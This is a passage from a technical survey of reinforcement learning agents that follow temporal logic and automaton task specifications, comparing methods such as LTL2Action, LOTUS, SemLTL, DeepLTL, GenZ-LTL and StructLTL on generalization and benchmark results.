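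Other cases are harder to avoid. Meng and Fan cite a theoretical result that graph networks can distinguish any two different syntax trees. This is useful when the trees have different meanings, but F b and F b ∨ F b have different trees and the same meaning. They tested this by copying parts of a formula, such as by turning A ∧ B into A ∧ B ∧ B. Every correct solution stays correct, but all the encoders did worse as the number of copies grew. Graph and tree encoders declined less, and in most cases their results on the modified formulas still beat the sequence encoders' results on the unmodified ones.

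Simplifying the formula first, as LTL2Action does with Spot, removes many of these differences, but probably not all of them.

### LOTUS: training embeddings to reflect behaviour

*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) proposes an encoder called LOTUS whose training takes behaviour into account. LOTUS uses the same graph and edge types as LTL2Action, but adds two forms of attention from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. One works separately within each edge type, and the other combines information from the whole formula.

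In LTL2Action, the encoder improves only through corrections passed back from the action network. LOTUS trains the encoder as a separate policy whose "action" is the embedding. The encoder outputs the centre of a normal distribution, the agent receives a random sample from that distribution, and training makes samples that lead to high rewards more likely.

This randomness can make the embeddings unstable, so the researchers add a bisimulation loss, which compares formulas by their consequences. For two formulas i and j with embeddings z_i and z_j, it pushes the encoder towards

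‖z_i − z_j‖₁ = |r_i − r_j| + γ W₂(P_i, P_j)

Here r is the expected reward, P is the predicted distribution of the next embedding, and W₂ measures the distance between two such distributions. If an agent behaves the same way under two equivalent formulas, it gets the same rewards and is left with equivalent formulas, so the embeddings of the original two should end up close together. The experiments show that embeddings cluster by task family, but this could also result from similar syntax, and the experiments don't test pairs of equivalent formulas.

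Zhang and colleagues prove that grouping similar formulas changes the optimal value by at most 2(ε + L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where ε is the size of the groups, L is the encoder's largest error in the distances, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. The bound is loose. With ε + L = 0.01, c = 0.5 and LetterWorld's γ of 0.94, it allows a change of 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ZoneEnv's γ of 0.998, it allows a change of 20, which is larger than the whole scale.

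In the researchers' own tests, LOTUS scored higher than LTL2Action on larger tasks:

| Larger tasks | LTL2Action | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, longer avoidance | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LetterWorld, more parallel avoidance | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| LetterWorld, longer partially ordered | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| LetterWorld, more parallel partially ordered | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, longer avoidance | 0.93 | 1.00 |
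| ZoneEnv, more parallel avoidance | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Much of this could be chance. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 differences between LOTUS and LTL2Action across both worlds, including on familiar tasks, and only 3 were statistically significant. LOTUS also never differed significantly from a version with the same architecture but without the new training method, so there is little evidence that the bisimulation loss helps with new formulas. Three other competitors did no better on familiar LetterWorld avoidance tasks than an agent with no access to the formula. They had evidently failed to learn these tasks, so beating them there is little evidence of generalization.

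The results were more often significant in four tasks where a robot hand manipulates objects such as taps and toilet lids. On unseen objects, LOTUS succeeded in 34% to 79% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 60% for LTL2Action. But the formula stayed the same in these tests.

LOTUS seems to handle long sequences better than LTL2Action, but its score also drops sharply as they get longer. In partially-ordered LetterWorld tasks with 25 subgoals, LOTUS scored 0.98 and LTL2Action scored 0.81. With 30 subgoals the scores were 0.62 and 0.23, and with 35 they were 0.06 and 0.01. LOTUS is also limited to co-safe tasks. The researchers suggest that adding Büchi automata could extend it to tasks that never end, such as patrols.

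## What is gained by giving the policy an automaton instead of the formula?

An automaton spares the network from having to learn the meaning of F and U from rewards, as a formula encoder must, because its transitions already encode what those operators require. In the four-state automaton for the running example, ¬y U (g ∧ F b), a yellow label leads from *Start* to *Failed* and a green label leads to *Halfway*. The network only has to find a good path from the current state to *Done*, though the best path still depends on the environment.

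For tasks that finish, researchers use a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), in which each state and label lead to exactly one next state. A standard algorithm reduces any DFA to a unique smallest form. The formulas F b and F b ∨ F b therefore become the same two-state automaton, whereas a formula encoder gives them different embeddings. DFAs can also express tasks that LTL can't, such as "toggle the light switch an even number of times".

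The drawback is that an automaton can be much larger than the formula. The formula for "visit ten places in any order" is ten short pieces joined by "and", but its smallest DFA has 1,024 states.

### Conjunctions of small automata

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this growth by keeping the parts of a task separate. Its policy receives a compositional DFA, a set of DFAs all of which the agent must satisfy. The ten places then need ten automata with two states each, or 20 states in total. This only helps if the task splits into parts joined by "and".

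A program turns the set into a single graph:

1. Each automaton state becomes a node, with a mark if it is the current, an accepting or a rejecting state.
2. Each transition also becomes a node, which lists the labels that trigger it.
3. The edges run backwards, so that information flows from the goal to the current state.
4. An extra "AND" node receives an edge from the current state of every automaton.

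A graph attention network then updates all the nodes several times. In each update, node v takes a weighted average over its neighbours, which include v itself:

h′_v = Σ_{u ∈ N(v)} α_vu W h_u

The weight α_vu depends on the contents of both nodes, whereas in LTL2Action the weights depend only on the type of edge. The network computes a score a · LeakyReLU(W′h_v + W h_u) for each neighbour u, where a, W and W′ are learned, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. After eight updates, the AND node's vector of 32 numbers is the embedding of the task.

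Each transition spans two edges in this graph, so after eight updates the AND node has received the labels of only the next four transitions. As in LTL2Action, later transitions come within range as the agent makes progress. After every step, a program moves each automaton to its new state and minimises it again, which removes the parts that no longer matter.

### Which automata to train on

Automata have no natural distribution to train on, and redirecting a single transition can produce a very different task. Yalcinkaya and colleagues start by observing that every transition is a small reach-avoid problem. To get from *Start* to *Halfway*, the robot must bring about green and avoid yellow. A path through an automaton is a sequence of such problems.

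Their sampler first generates a random reach-avoid sequence as a DFA. It then mutates the DFA by redirecting random transitions and minimising the result. For example, a mutation of the running example could send yellow from *Halfway* back to *Start*, so that touching yellow after green undoes the robot's progress. The researchers call the results reach-avoid derived (RAD) automata. The encoder first trains on them in an artificial world like LTLBootcamp. The training tasks contain at most five automata with at most ten states each.

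In LetterWorld, policies without pretraining barely learned the RAD tasks, while policies with a pretrained and frozen encoder satisfied over 95% of them. Another policy with the same encoder trained only on sets of one-step tasks, but still satisfied about 90% of RAD tasks, most of which have several steps. In ZoneEnv, agents could handle ten short automata at once but did worse on sequences of five or more steps, possibly because they ran out of time.

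The RAD-trained policy did about as well on LTL2Action's own LetterWorld task families as LTL2Action agents trained on them, and sometimes better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automata, because the network architecture and training tasks also differ. Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that random formulas that are interesting and satisfiable are harder to generate than such automata. If so, automata have a practical advantage in making varied training tasks easier to produce.

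### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

If an encoder gives two different tasks the same embedding, a policy that sees only the embedding can't tell them apart. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent this, with a proof that the method preserves optimality.

The method measures how differently two automata respond to the same labels. Let R(A, a) be 1 if label a leaves automaton A in its accepting state, −1 if it leaves A in its rejecting state, and 0 otherwise. Write A_a for what remains of A after label a. The distance between A and B is

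d(A, B) = max over labels a of [ |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ d(A_a, B_a) ]

The automata for F b and F g are a nonzero distance apart because a blue label completes only the first task. The distance is 0 exactly when no sequence of labels can distinguish the two tasks. During training, a second network searches for the labels that best separate a pair of automata, and the encoder learns to make the distance between their embeddings match the distance between the automata.

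The theorem states that if training maximises its objective exactly, then for every environment and labelling function, the best policy that sees the embeddings does as well as the best policy that sees the automata themselves. It rests on four assumptions:

- All the automata use the same labels and have at most n states, and the set includes everything that can remain of them after some labels.
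- Once an automaton accepts or rejects, later labels can't change the outcome.
- The encoder has enough capacity to give every automaton its own embedding.
- Training finds the exact maximum. The researchers use PPO and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee this.

The theorem shows that the representation allows for a good policy, but training may not find it. Nor does the theorem explain generalization to new tasks. Giving each automaton a serial number would also preserve all the information, but a policy could hardly use serial numbers to handle a new task. If the embeddings help with new tasks, it is probably because they place similar tasks close together.

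The proof also seems to have a gap. The method scales every embedding to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two can be more than 2 apart. But the paper defines the rewards so that an automaton that has accepted gets 1 for every further label, and one that has rejected gets −1. The distance between them is therefore 2 / (1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9, and no encoder can match it. If the rewards stopped when a task ended, no distance would exceed 2, but the proof would still have to show that the embeddings can match all the distances at once.

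A second theorem shows that the problem is learnable, in the sense that the number of clearly suboptimal decisions certain algorithms make is at most polynomial in the number of environment states times the number of automata. The number of automata can be enormous. For an automaton with 12 letters and ten states, two of them final, there are 10⁹⁶ ways to fill in the transitions, although some describe the same task.

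In experiments, no two different tasks had the same embedding, even among automata with 11 to 20 states, although training used automata with at most ten. But embeddings counted as different if they were more than 10⁻⁸ apart, and a policy might not react to such a small difference. More usefully, policies for reach-avoid tasks learned better with the new embeddings than with those from 2024.

### One automaton for each member of a team

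*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to teams of two or four agents. In its method, ACC-MARL, each agent has its own automaton, and the team succeeds only if every agent completes its task. The agents move on a grid and visit numbered tokens. Some tokens are behind doors that open only while an agent stands on a matching button, so agents often have to help each other. Each policy therefore receives the embeddings of all the agents' remaining tasks.

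A reward for team success alone is too rare to learn from, so each agent also gets a bonus of γ when it completes its own task. It then loses 1 − γ on every step until the team finishes. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.01 per step. Bonuses of this form don't change which team behaviour is optimal. Without them, every version of the method got stuck in poor solutions.

The trained agents learned to hold doors open for each other. In one run, an agent had the task "reach token 0, or reach token 1 and then token 5". Its partner, which had no task of its own, stood on a button so the first agent could take the shorter option.

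The value functions can also decide which agent gets which task. Before an episode starts, a program tries every possible assignment, adds up the agents' predicted values and picks the assignment with the highest total. This is optimal only if the predictions are accurate. The table gives success rates on RAD tasks for agents that learned their own embeddings during training:

| Layout | Random assignment | Assignment by value |
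|---|---|---|
| Rooms, two agents | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Rooms, four agents | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Buttons, two agents | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Buttons, four agents | 0.57 | 0.58 |

In the Buttons layouts, the agents start in nearly equivalent positions, so it makes little difference who gets which task. Four agents have 24 possible assignments, which are easy to try exhaustively, but ten agents have more than 3.6 million.

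The evidence for pretrained embeddings is mixed. In the two-agent Buttons layout, agents succeeded on 82% of RAD tasks with pretrained embeddings and 86% without them. With four agents, the success rates were 74% with pretrained embeddings and 57% without. But four-agent training without pretrained embeddings ran out of memory, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues had to halve the number of parallel environments, which may explain part of the gap. When the automata had up to ten states instead of five, the success rate of the two-agent team with pretrained embeddings fell from 82% to 52%.

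### Tasks that never end

Tasks such as "keep returning to blue forever" need a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. Multitask methods that cover all of LTL, such as DeepLTL, use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), whose states form two groups. A run starts in the first group, which has no accepting states, and can jump to the second group at most once. All other transitions depend only on the labels and stay within a group.

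Abate and colleagues illustrate the jump with F r ∧ FG y, or "reach red at some point, and eventually stay in yellow for good". The automaton has three states besides failure:

- *q₀*: the robot has not yet reached red. A red label leads to q₁.
- *q₁*: the robot has reached red. No label changes anything, but the robot can jump to q₂.
- *q₂*: this is the accepting state. A yellow label keeps the automaton here, and any other label means failure.

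The robot cannot tell from any finite sequence of labels that it has entered yellow for the last time, so it has to commit to staying. The policy makes this commitment by taking the jump, an extra action that changes the automaton's state but nothing in the environment. The robot fails if it jumps and later leaves yellow. It also fails if it never jumps, even if it stays in yellow forever. With some LDBAs, an agent would need to know the future to choose its jumps well, but the standard translations from LTL produce automata without this problem.

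An agent can learn such tasks from a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. As with finite tasks, ordinary discounting can favour speed over reliability. At γ = 0.998, a policy that visits an accepting state every 10 steps in 60% of runs, and never in the rest, has an expected return of about 30. A policy that visits one every 20 steps in all runs has an expected return of about 24. Other discounting schemes correct this bias, but Abate and colleagues keep ordinary discounting because they find it gives a better training signal.

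### SemLTL: describing each state with formulas

Older translations only number the states of an automaton, which gives the policy no information about the task. In SemLTL, which Abate and colleagues introduced in February 2026, each state carries up to two formulas. The *main formula* describes what remains to be done, as in formula progression. The *breakpoint formula* handles tasks such as G F b, whose main formula never changes. The breakpoint formula for G F b is F b. When the robot reaches blue, F b becomes true, the automaton registers an accepting visit, and the breakpoint formula resets to F b.

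A program converts these formulas into numbers for the policy. The most important feature is based on *trueness*, a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. To compute trueness, the program replaces each outermost temporal subformula with a yes-or-no variable and finds the fraction of assignments that make the result true.

For F r ∧ FG y, the result is x₁ ∧ x₂. Only one of the four assignments makes both variables true, so the trueness is 0.25. After the robot reaches red, FG y remains. This is a single variable, so the trueness is 0.5. The feature for each label is the change that it would cause:

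| Remaining formula | Label | Trueness before | Trueness after | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F r ∧ FG y | red | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| F r ∧ FG y | yellow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| G y | no colour | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The policy's input therefore shows immediately which labels help and which do harm. But trueness covers only the next step, so SemLTL adds a feature for each pair of propositions that estimates how important the second will be once the first has happened. For red followed by yellow, this feature is 1, so the input shows before the robot reaches red that it will need yellow next. The number of these features grows with the square of the number of propositions.

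Trueness ignores how temporal subformulas relate to each other. For example, F r ∧ G ¬r ("reach red and never touch red") is impossible to satisfy but has a trueness of 0.25. Trueness also depends on how the formula is written. The running example φ has a trueness of 0.5, and after green, progression gives F b ∨ φ, with a trueness of 0.75. If the program simplifies this to F b, the trueness is 0.5, so reaching green no longer increases it.

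### What happens when automata get large

SemLTL builds each automaton state only when the run reaches it, whereas DeepLTL builds the entire automaton first and searches it for the best path. Abate and colleagues compared both with LTL2Action in LetterWorld. The table gives success rates on finite tasks, and "timeout" means the method failed to choose any action within 600 seconds.

| Task | Automaton states | States built by SemLTL | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
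|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Any of 2 three-step avoidance sequences | 39 | 4.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Any of 3 such sequences | 233 | 5.4 | 0.57 | timeout | 0.99 |
| Any of 4 such sequences | 753 | 5.6 | 0.42 | timeout | 0.99 |
| Any of 6 four-step sequences, one letter always forbidden | 1,072 | 6.8 | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 |
| Reach a goal while obeying 5 "if this, then that" rules | 56 | 2.5 | 0.86 | timeout | 1.00 |

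DeepLTL times out because it lists every path that doesn't repeat a state. An automaton with ten states can have almost 10 million such paths if every state leads to every other. The number of paths matters more than the number of states. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs on tasks that averaged 83 states, but timed out on rule-based tasks that averaged 28. The rules can probably come into play in many different orders, which creates many paths. When DeepLTL finished, it was about as successful as SemLTL. The timeouts therefore come from exhaustive search, and other ways of using an automaton may avoid them.

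The comparison with LTL2Action is more informative about the choice of input. On finite tasks SemLTL has no breakpoint formula, so both methods track the same remaining formula and differ mainly in how they present it to the policy. LTL2Action's network infers the effect of each label from the syntax, while SemLTL's program calculates it in advance. Much of SemLTL's advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come from this calculation, which doesn't require an automaton. Training also played a part, since LTL2Action was trained only on "until" tasks in LetterWorld and some of the tests contained "eventually". But LTL2Action also did much worse than SemLTL on the avoidance sequences, which use only "until".

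For tasks that never end, where LTL2Action does not apply, Abate and colleagues counted visits to accepting states. One set of ZoneEnv tasks required the robot to visit five colours in order and eventually stay in a given zone. On these tasks, SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits in episodes of up to 5,000 steps and DeepLTL averaged 914, with large differences between training runs for both. The counts measure how well the robot stays in the zone during an episode, but no finite test can show that it would stay there forever.

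## Should the policy see the next subgoal or the whole plan?

A program can choose one path through the automaton and give the policy a list of what to bring about and what to avoid along the way, so the policy can act without a description of the whole automaton. Of the four methods that do this, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL show the policy only the current item, which makes learning easier. DeepLTL and StructLTL show it the entire list, so it can prepare for later items while it works on the first.

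### From paths to reach-avoid sequences

The program first searches for paths that lead from the current automaton state to a loop containing an accepting state. For a task that finishes, the loop is a single state such as *Done*. Each step of a path, from state qᵢ to state qᵢ₊₁, then gives two sets of labels:

- Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that move the automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁.
- Aᵢ⁻ contains the labels that move it from qᵢ to any other state. Labels that leave it in qᵢ belong to neither set.

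The pairs (A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), … form a reach-avoid sequence. The running example, ¬y U (g ∧ F b), has only one path to success, through *Start*, *Halfway* and *Done*:

| Step | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| *Start* to *Halfway* | green | yellow |
| *Halfway* to *Done* | blue | nothing |
| *Done* to *Done*, forever | anything | nothing |

A task with several solutions has several sequences. For example, "reach blue and reach green", F b ∧ F g, has one that starts with blue and one that starts with green. The definition of Aᵢ⁻ is too strict for such tasks, because on the blue-first path it forbids a harmless early visit to green. In DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate therefore forbid only labels that would lower the agent's estimated prospects by more than a set threshold. StructLTL forbids labels that make success impossible or send the automaton back to an earlier state on the path.

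Tasks that never end have infinite sequences, such as blue, green, blue, green and so on. DeepLTL and StructLTL cut these off after a fixed number of rounds.

### GCRL-LTL: a planned route, one goal at a time

*Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Zhu and Mao, 2023) trains an agent only to reach goals, such as a zone of a given colour. A graph search handles the formula at test time, so the agent doesn't need to be trained on a large sample of formulas.

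The search gives each transition of the Büchi automaton a weight of −log V, where V is the agent's value for reaching the goal on that transition, and looks for the path with the lowest total weight. This is the path with the highest product of values, because the total weight is −log of that product. Suppose a robot can finish a task by reaching magenta, with a value of 0.7, or by reaching green and then blue, with values of 0.9 and 0.8. The first route has a weight of 0.36 and the second has 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, so the robot goes to green.

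The search looks ahead, but the policy that drives the robot has no information about blue while it is on its way to green. Jackermeier and Abate also object that GCRL-LTL accounts for prohibitions only when it carries out a path, not when it chooses one. In their example task, "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue", the agent should choose yellow from the start if the way to green is riskier.

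### GenZ-LTL: avoidance as a hard constraint

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) also shows the policy a single subgoal, but includes what it must avoid. In the running example, the policy receives "reach green, avoid yellow" until it reaches green, and then "reach blue, avoid nothing". During training, a program draws a new random subgoal whenever the robot completes one.

Most other methods discourage violations with a reward of −1. A policy may still risk this penalty if the risky route saves enough time. Suppose γ is 0.998 and a robot can reach green safely in 200 steps, or in 100 steps with a 5% chance of touching yellow at step 50. The expected return is 0.67 for the safe route and 0.95 × 0.82 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.73 for the risky one, so a policy that maximises reward takes the risky route.

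GenZ-LTL avoids this trade by separating safety from reward. It uses a function h(s) that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The safety value of a policy is the highest h that the robot encounters:

V_h(s, σ) = max over t of h(s_t)

Here σ is the current subgoal. If V_h is at most 0, the robot never enters a forbidden state. The ideal training problem is then

maximise the expected V_r(s, σ), subject to V_h(s, σ) ≤ 0

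where V_r is the usual discounted reward for reaching the goal. The constraint applies to starting states from which the robot can stay safe. From any other starting state, the policy should make V_h as small as possible.

Nobody knows in advance which states allow safe behaviour, so the researchers solve an approximate version. In simplified form, it is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of the expected value of V_r(s, σ) − λ(s, σ) V_h(s, σ)

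The multiplier λ sets how heavily a violation is penalized. Training raises λ wherever the policy still breaks the constraint, so the penalty for a risky shortcut keeps growing. Unlike a fixed penalty of −1, λ can also differ between states.

The constraint is guaranteed to hold only in the ideal problem, since a trained network can still make mistakes. On finite tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL violated the specification in at most 2% of runs. Another task required the agent to keep returning to blue and green without ever touching yellow or magenta, in runs ten times as long as training episodes. GenZ-LTL violated that specification in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL.

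### Sorting observations by role

GenZ-LTL's second idea is to discard the colours. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. Once the subgoal is "reach green, avoid yellow and magenta", the policy needs only the distances to the goal and to the nearest forbidden zone. A program therefore gives the policy the readings for green and a second set that contains, for each direction, the shorter of the distances to yellow and magenta. It omits the readings for blue.

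The policy now receives the same kind of input whatever the colours are. Four colours that never overlap give 32 possible subgoals, because each colour to reach can be paired with eight possible sets of others to avoid. The policy would have to learn how to respond to all 32 without the reduction, but with it, practice at reaching green while avoiding yellow also counts as practice at reaching blue while avoiding magenta.

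This reduction works only if the observation splits into identical parts, one for each proposition or combination of propositions, and someone has specified how to merge the parts to avoid. Distance readings for coloured zones meet both conditions. Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply it in the warehouse environment, where propositions include "carrying a crate", so they gave GenZ-LTL the subgoal as a list of ones and zeros instead.

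GenZ-LTL can also abandon a subgoal, switching to the next-best alternative if the robot takes much longer than subgoals took in training. Guo and colleagues tested this on "avoid yellow until you are in blue and green at once, or in magenta". The first option was impossible because no zones overlapped, but they placed blue and green closer to the robot. The other methods tended to get stuck there, while GenZ-LTL could switch to magenta. Switching is safe because the robot has obeyed the prohibitions in the meantime. But switching cannot undo an earlier choice, so the robot may run out of subgoals even when the original task was possible.

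### DeepLTL: a policy that sees every remaining step

DeepLTL trains a policy on random reach-avoid sequences. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence, −1 for doing anything the current step forbids, and 0 otherwise. Training starts with one-step sequences and moves to harder ones as the agent improves.

The reward comes only at the end, so the value of a move includes its effect on later steps, as in LPOPL. In the running example, the policy can therefore learn to prefer a green zone next to blue, because its input includes "reach blue".

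To encode a set of labels A, the network gives each label a a learned vector v_a, adds the vectors up, and applies a learned function f:

e_A = f( Σ_{a ∈ A} v_a )

Each encoding is a sum over labels, so the order of the labels doesn't affect it. The network joins the encodings of Aᵢ⁺ and Aᵢ⁻ for each step, then runs a GRU over the steps from last to first. The current step comes last because it matters most for the next action.

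At test time, the agent picks the sequence with the highest value among those for its current automaton state, using the value function from training, V(s, σ), where σ is now a whole sequence. It follows this sequence until the automaton state changes, then chooses again. This accounts for prohibitions, because the chance of a −1 lowers the value of a risky sequence.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with GCRL-LTL on complex tasks that finish. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% to 98% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 85% to 89%. DeepLTL also needed 23% to 42% fewer steps. On one LetterWorld task, both succeeded every time, but DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6. The two methods are also trained differently, so lookahead may not explain the whole difference.

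### StructLTL: formulas in place of lists of labels

Listing labels works well when only one proposition can be true at a time. Otherwise the lists become long. Take four propositions a, b, c and d that can be true in any combination, and suppose the automaton advances on any of these four labels:

{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}

These four labels are exactly the ones that contain a but not c, so the formula a ∧ ¬c is equivalent to the list. With ten propositions, the same formula would stand for 256 labels. DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each label, so it has to learn from experience what the labels have in common.

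StructLTL, which Jackermeier and colleagues introduced in February 2026, replaces each list with an equivalent Boolean formula. The formula is an "or" of clauses, and each clause is an "and" of propositions or negated propositions. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design, finds the shortest such formula once per task, before the agent starts.

The encoder follows the same two levels:

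z = f_∨( Σᵢ f_∧( Σⱼ Π(e_{aᵢⱼ}) ) )

Here e_{aᵢⱼ} is the learned vector of the j-th proposition in clause i. Π leaves the vector unchanged if the proposition is positive and multiplies it by a learned matrix if the proposition is negated. The inner sum combines the parts of a clause, the outer sum combines the clauses, and f_∧ and f_∨ are learned functions. For a ∧ ¬c, the network adds the vector for a to the transformed vector for c, then applies f_∧ and then f_∨. The network can reuse what it has learned about a and c in any other formula that contains them.

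An earlier version of the method encoded the formulas with a graph network. In StructLTL, a graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable, and a GRU over the symbols had trouble with complex formulas. The two-level encoder worked better than both.

StructLTL uses attention to account for later steps in the plan. Let zᵢ be the encoding of step i, covering both what to reach and what to avoid. The network computes a relevance score for every step from z₁ and zᵢ, then subtracts a penalty of m(i − 1). A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the vector h is the weighted average of the step encodings after a learned transformation. The policy receives z₁ + h, rescaled, so its input always includes the current step, adjusted for the steps that follow.

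The penalty makes distant steps count for less. If the relevance scores are equal, the second step gets 61% of the first step's weight in ZoneEnv, where m is 0.5, and less than 1% in the warehouse, where m is 5. The warehouse policy may therefore be close to myopic unless the learned scores outweigh the penalty.

The formulas seem to help most where propositions combine. On the five warehouse tasks with the most complex combinations, such as picking up a crate and a vase and putting both down in region B, StructLTL succeeded in 84% to 97% of runs and DeepLTL in 52% to 67%. Both trained on the same curriculum.

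### The conveyor-belt example

A myopic policy, which sees only the current subgoal, often just takes a longer route. But in some environments a poor first step is irreversible. Abate and colleagues built a small grid world to show this. The agent stands outside two rooms and can enter either by a one-way conveyor belt. It can get a parcel in either room, but one contains a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is one of the following, with equal probability:

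- F (parcel ∧ F hammer)
- F (parcel ∧ F wrench)

The first subgoal is "reach a parcel" in both cases. A myopic policy has the same input for both tasks, so it must choose a room in the same way. If it enters the hammer room with probability p, it succeeds with probability p on the first task and 1 − p on the second. The average is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

More training can't raise this, because p cancels out. A better search through the automaton doesn't help either, since each task has only one path. The policy itself needs information about what comes after the parcel. SemLTL, which gives the policy features about later steps, quickly learned to choose the right room, but it stayed at 50% without those features.

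### When purple removes green

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the same problem in a version of ZoneEnv where all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that needs both colours must therefore visit green first. Neither the formula nor its automaton specifies this order, so the robot has to learn it from experience.

On the three main tasks that depend on this order, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs, DeepLTL in 78% to 89% and StructLTL in 92% to 94%. The table shows these three tasks, followed by four from a separate experiment. The "chance" column gives the calculated success rate of an agent that picks at random among the colours that would advance the task and otherwise makes no mistakes.

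| Task | Chance | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then yellow with no red in between; also purple | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Green before any yellow; also yellow, purple or red | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Purple, green, yellow and red in any order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Purple and green in any order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Purple or red, then green | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
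| Yellow with no red before it, then green; also purple | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Red, then yellow, then green with no red in between; also purple | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

GenZ-LTL's results match the chance column almost exactly. In the last task, for example, the robot must choose something other than purple three times in a row, and the probability of doing so by chance is ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.13. GenZ-LTL picks the subgoal that looks best from the robot's position, and with random layouts purple is as likely to be the easiest as any other colour. It evidently reaches its subgoals without much trouble but fails because it chooses them in the wrong order.

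This weakness differs slightly from the one in the conveyor-belt example. Here each task has several paths, and the agent can avoid the trap by rejecting those where purple comes before green. A value function that takes whole sequences as input can learn to do this, even if the policy sees only one subgoal. Lookahead in the policy itself is still useful when a purple zone lies on the direct route to red, because it gives the robot a reason to drive around the zone.

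StructLTL's attention seems to help. A network given only the first step learned quickly at first, then levelled off below the full version. A GRU over the whole sequence ended up between the two.

### The case for one subgoal at a time

A single subgoal is much simpler to learn than a sequence. If there are 32 possible subgoals, there are about 1,000 sequences of two and more than 33 million sequences of five. DeepLTL can train on only a small fraction of the longer sequences, so it is likely to be given unfamiliar ones at test time. GenZ-LTL treats a long task as a series of familiar subgoals.

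Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks from the DeepLTL paper and on more complex tasks of their own. Step counts are averages over successful runs.

| Tasks | DeepLTL success | GenZ-LTL success | DeepLTL steps | GenZ-LTL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier tasks | 0.87 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 0.76 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| ZoneEnv, earlier tasks | 0.91 | 0.99 | 220 | 255 |
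| ZoneEnv, more complex | 0.87 | 0.98 | 505 | 409 |

In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL was faster on the earlier tasks and slower on the complex ones. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that DeepLTL had probably seen the shorter sequences in training and so could plan efficiently for them, but not for the longer ones.

The LetterWorld figures are less convincing. Jackermeier and Abate measured success rates of 97% to 100% for DeepLTL on their LetterWorld tasks, but Guo and colleagues measured 81% to 91% on four tasks from that work. Almost none of the failures were violations, so the agent must have run out of time. DeepLTL normally samples its actions, but Guo and colleagues made every policy deterministic for testing. An agent that always makes the same move in the same situation can go back and forth between two cells forever, which may account for much of the difference. In ZoneEnv, the two teams'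 figures for DeepLTL are close.

On the five purple-zone tasks where the order of purple and green matters less, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL both succeeded in at least 92% of runs, and GenZ-LTL was faster on all five. On one of these tasks, GenZ-LTL took 179 steps on average, compared with 222 for StructLTL and 276 for DeepLTL.

This advantage seems to come from the reduced observation rather than from seeing less of the plan. Without the reduction, GenZ-LTL took 281 steps on the same task, and across the five tasks it was about as fast and as successful as DeepLTL. In the warehouse, where the reduction doesn't apply, StructLTL had the higher success rate on eight of ten tasks. The largest gap was on a task to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without dropping it on the way, where StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 6%.

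## How well do these agents handle unseen formulas, and where do they fail?

A formula can be new in several ways, and an agent may handle some of them much better than others. Suppose an agent has trained on tasks like the running example, ¬y U (g ∧ F b). A new task might have:

- a longer sequence, such as five zones in order
- more alternatives, such as "blue, green or magenta"
- more things to avoid
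- a new conjunction, such as "be in region B while carrying a crate and a vase"
- a new proposition, such as a colour that never came up in training
- no end, such as "keep returning to blue forever"

Some of these changes make the task itself harder. An agent that interprets a five-zone formula correctly still has more chances to fail than with a two-zone formula. Adding alternatives, however, makes a task easier, so a drop in success rate in that case suggests that the agent has trouble interpreting the formula.

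### SpecRLBench

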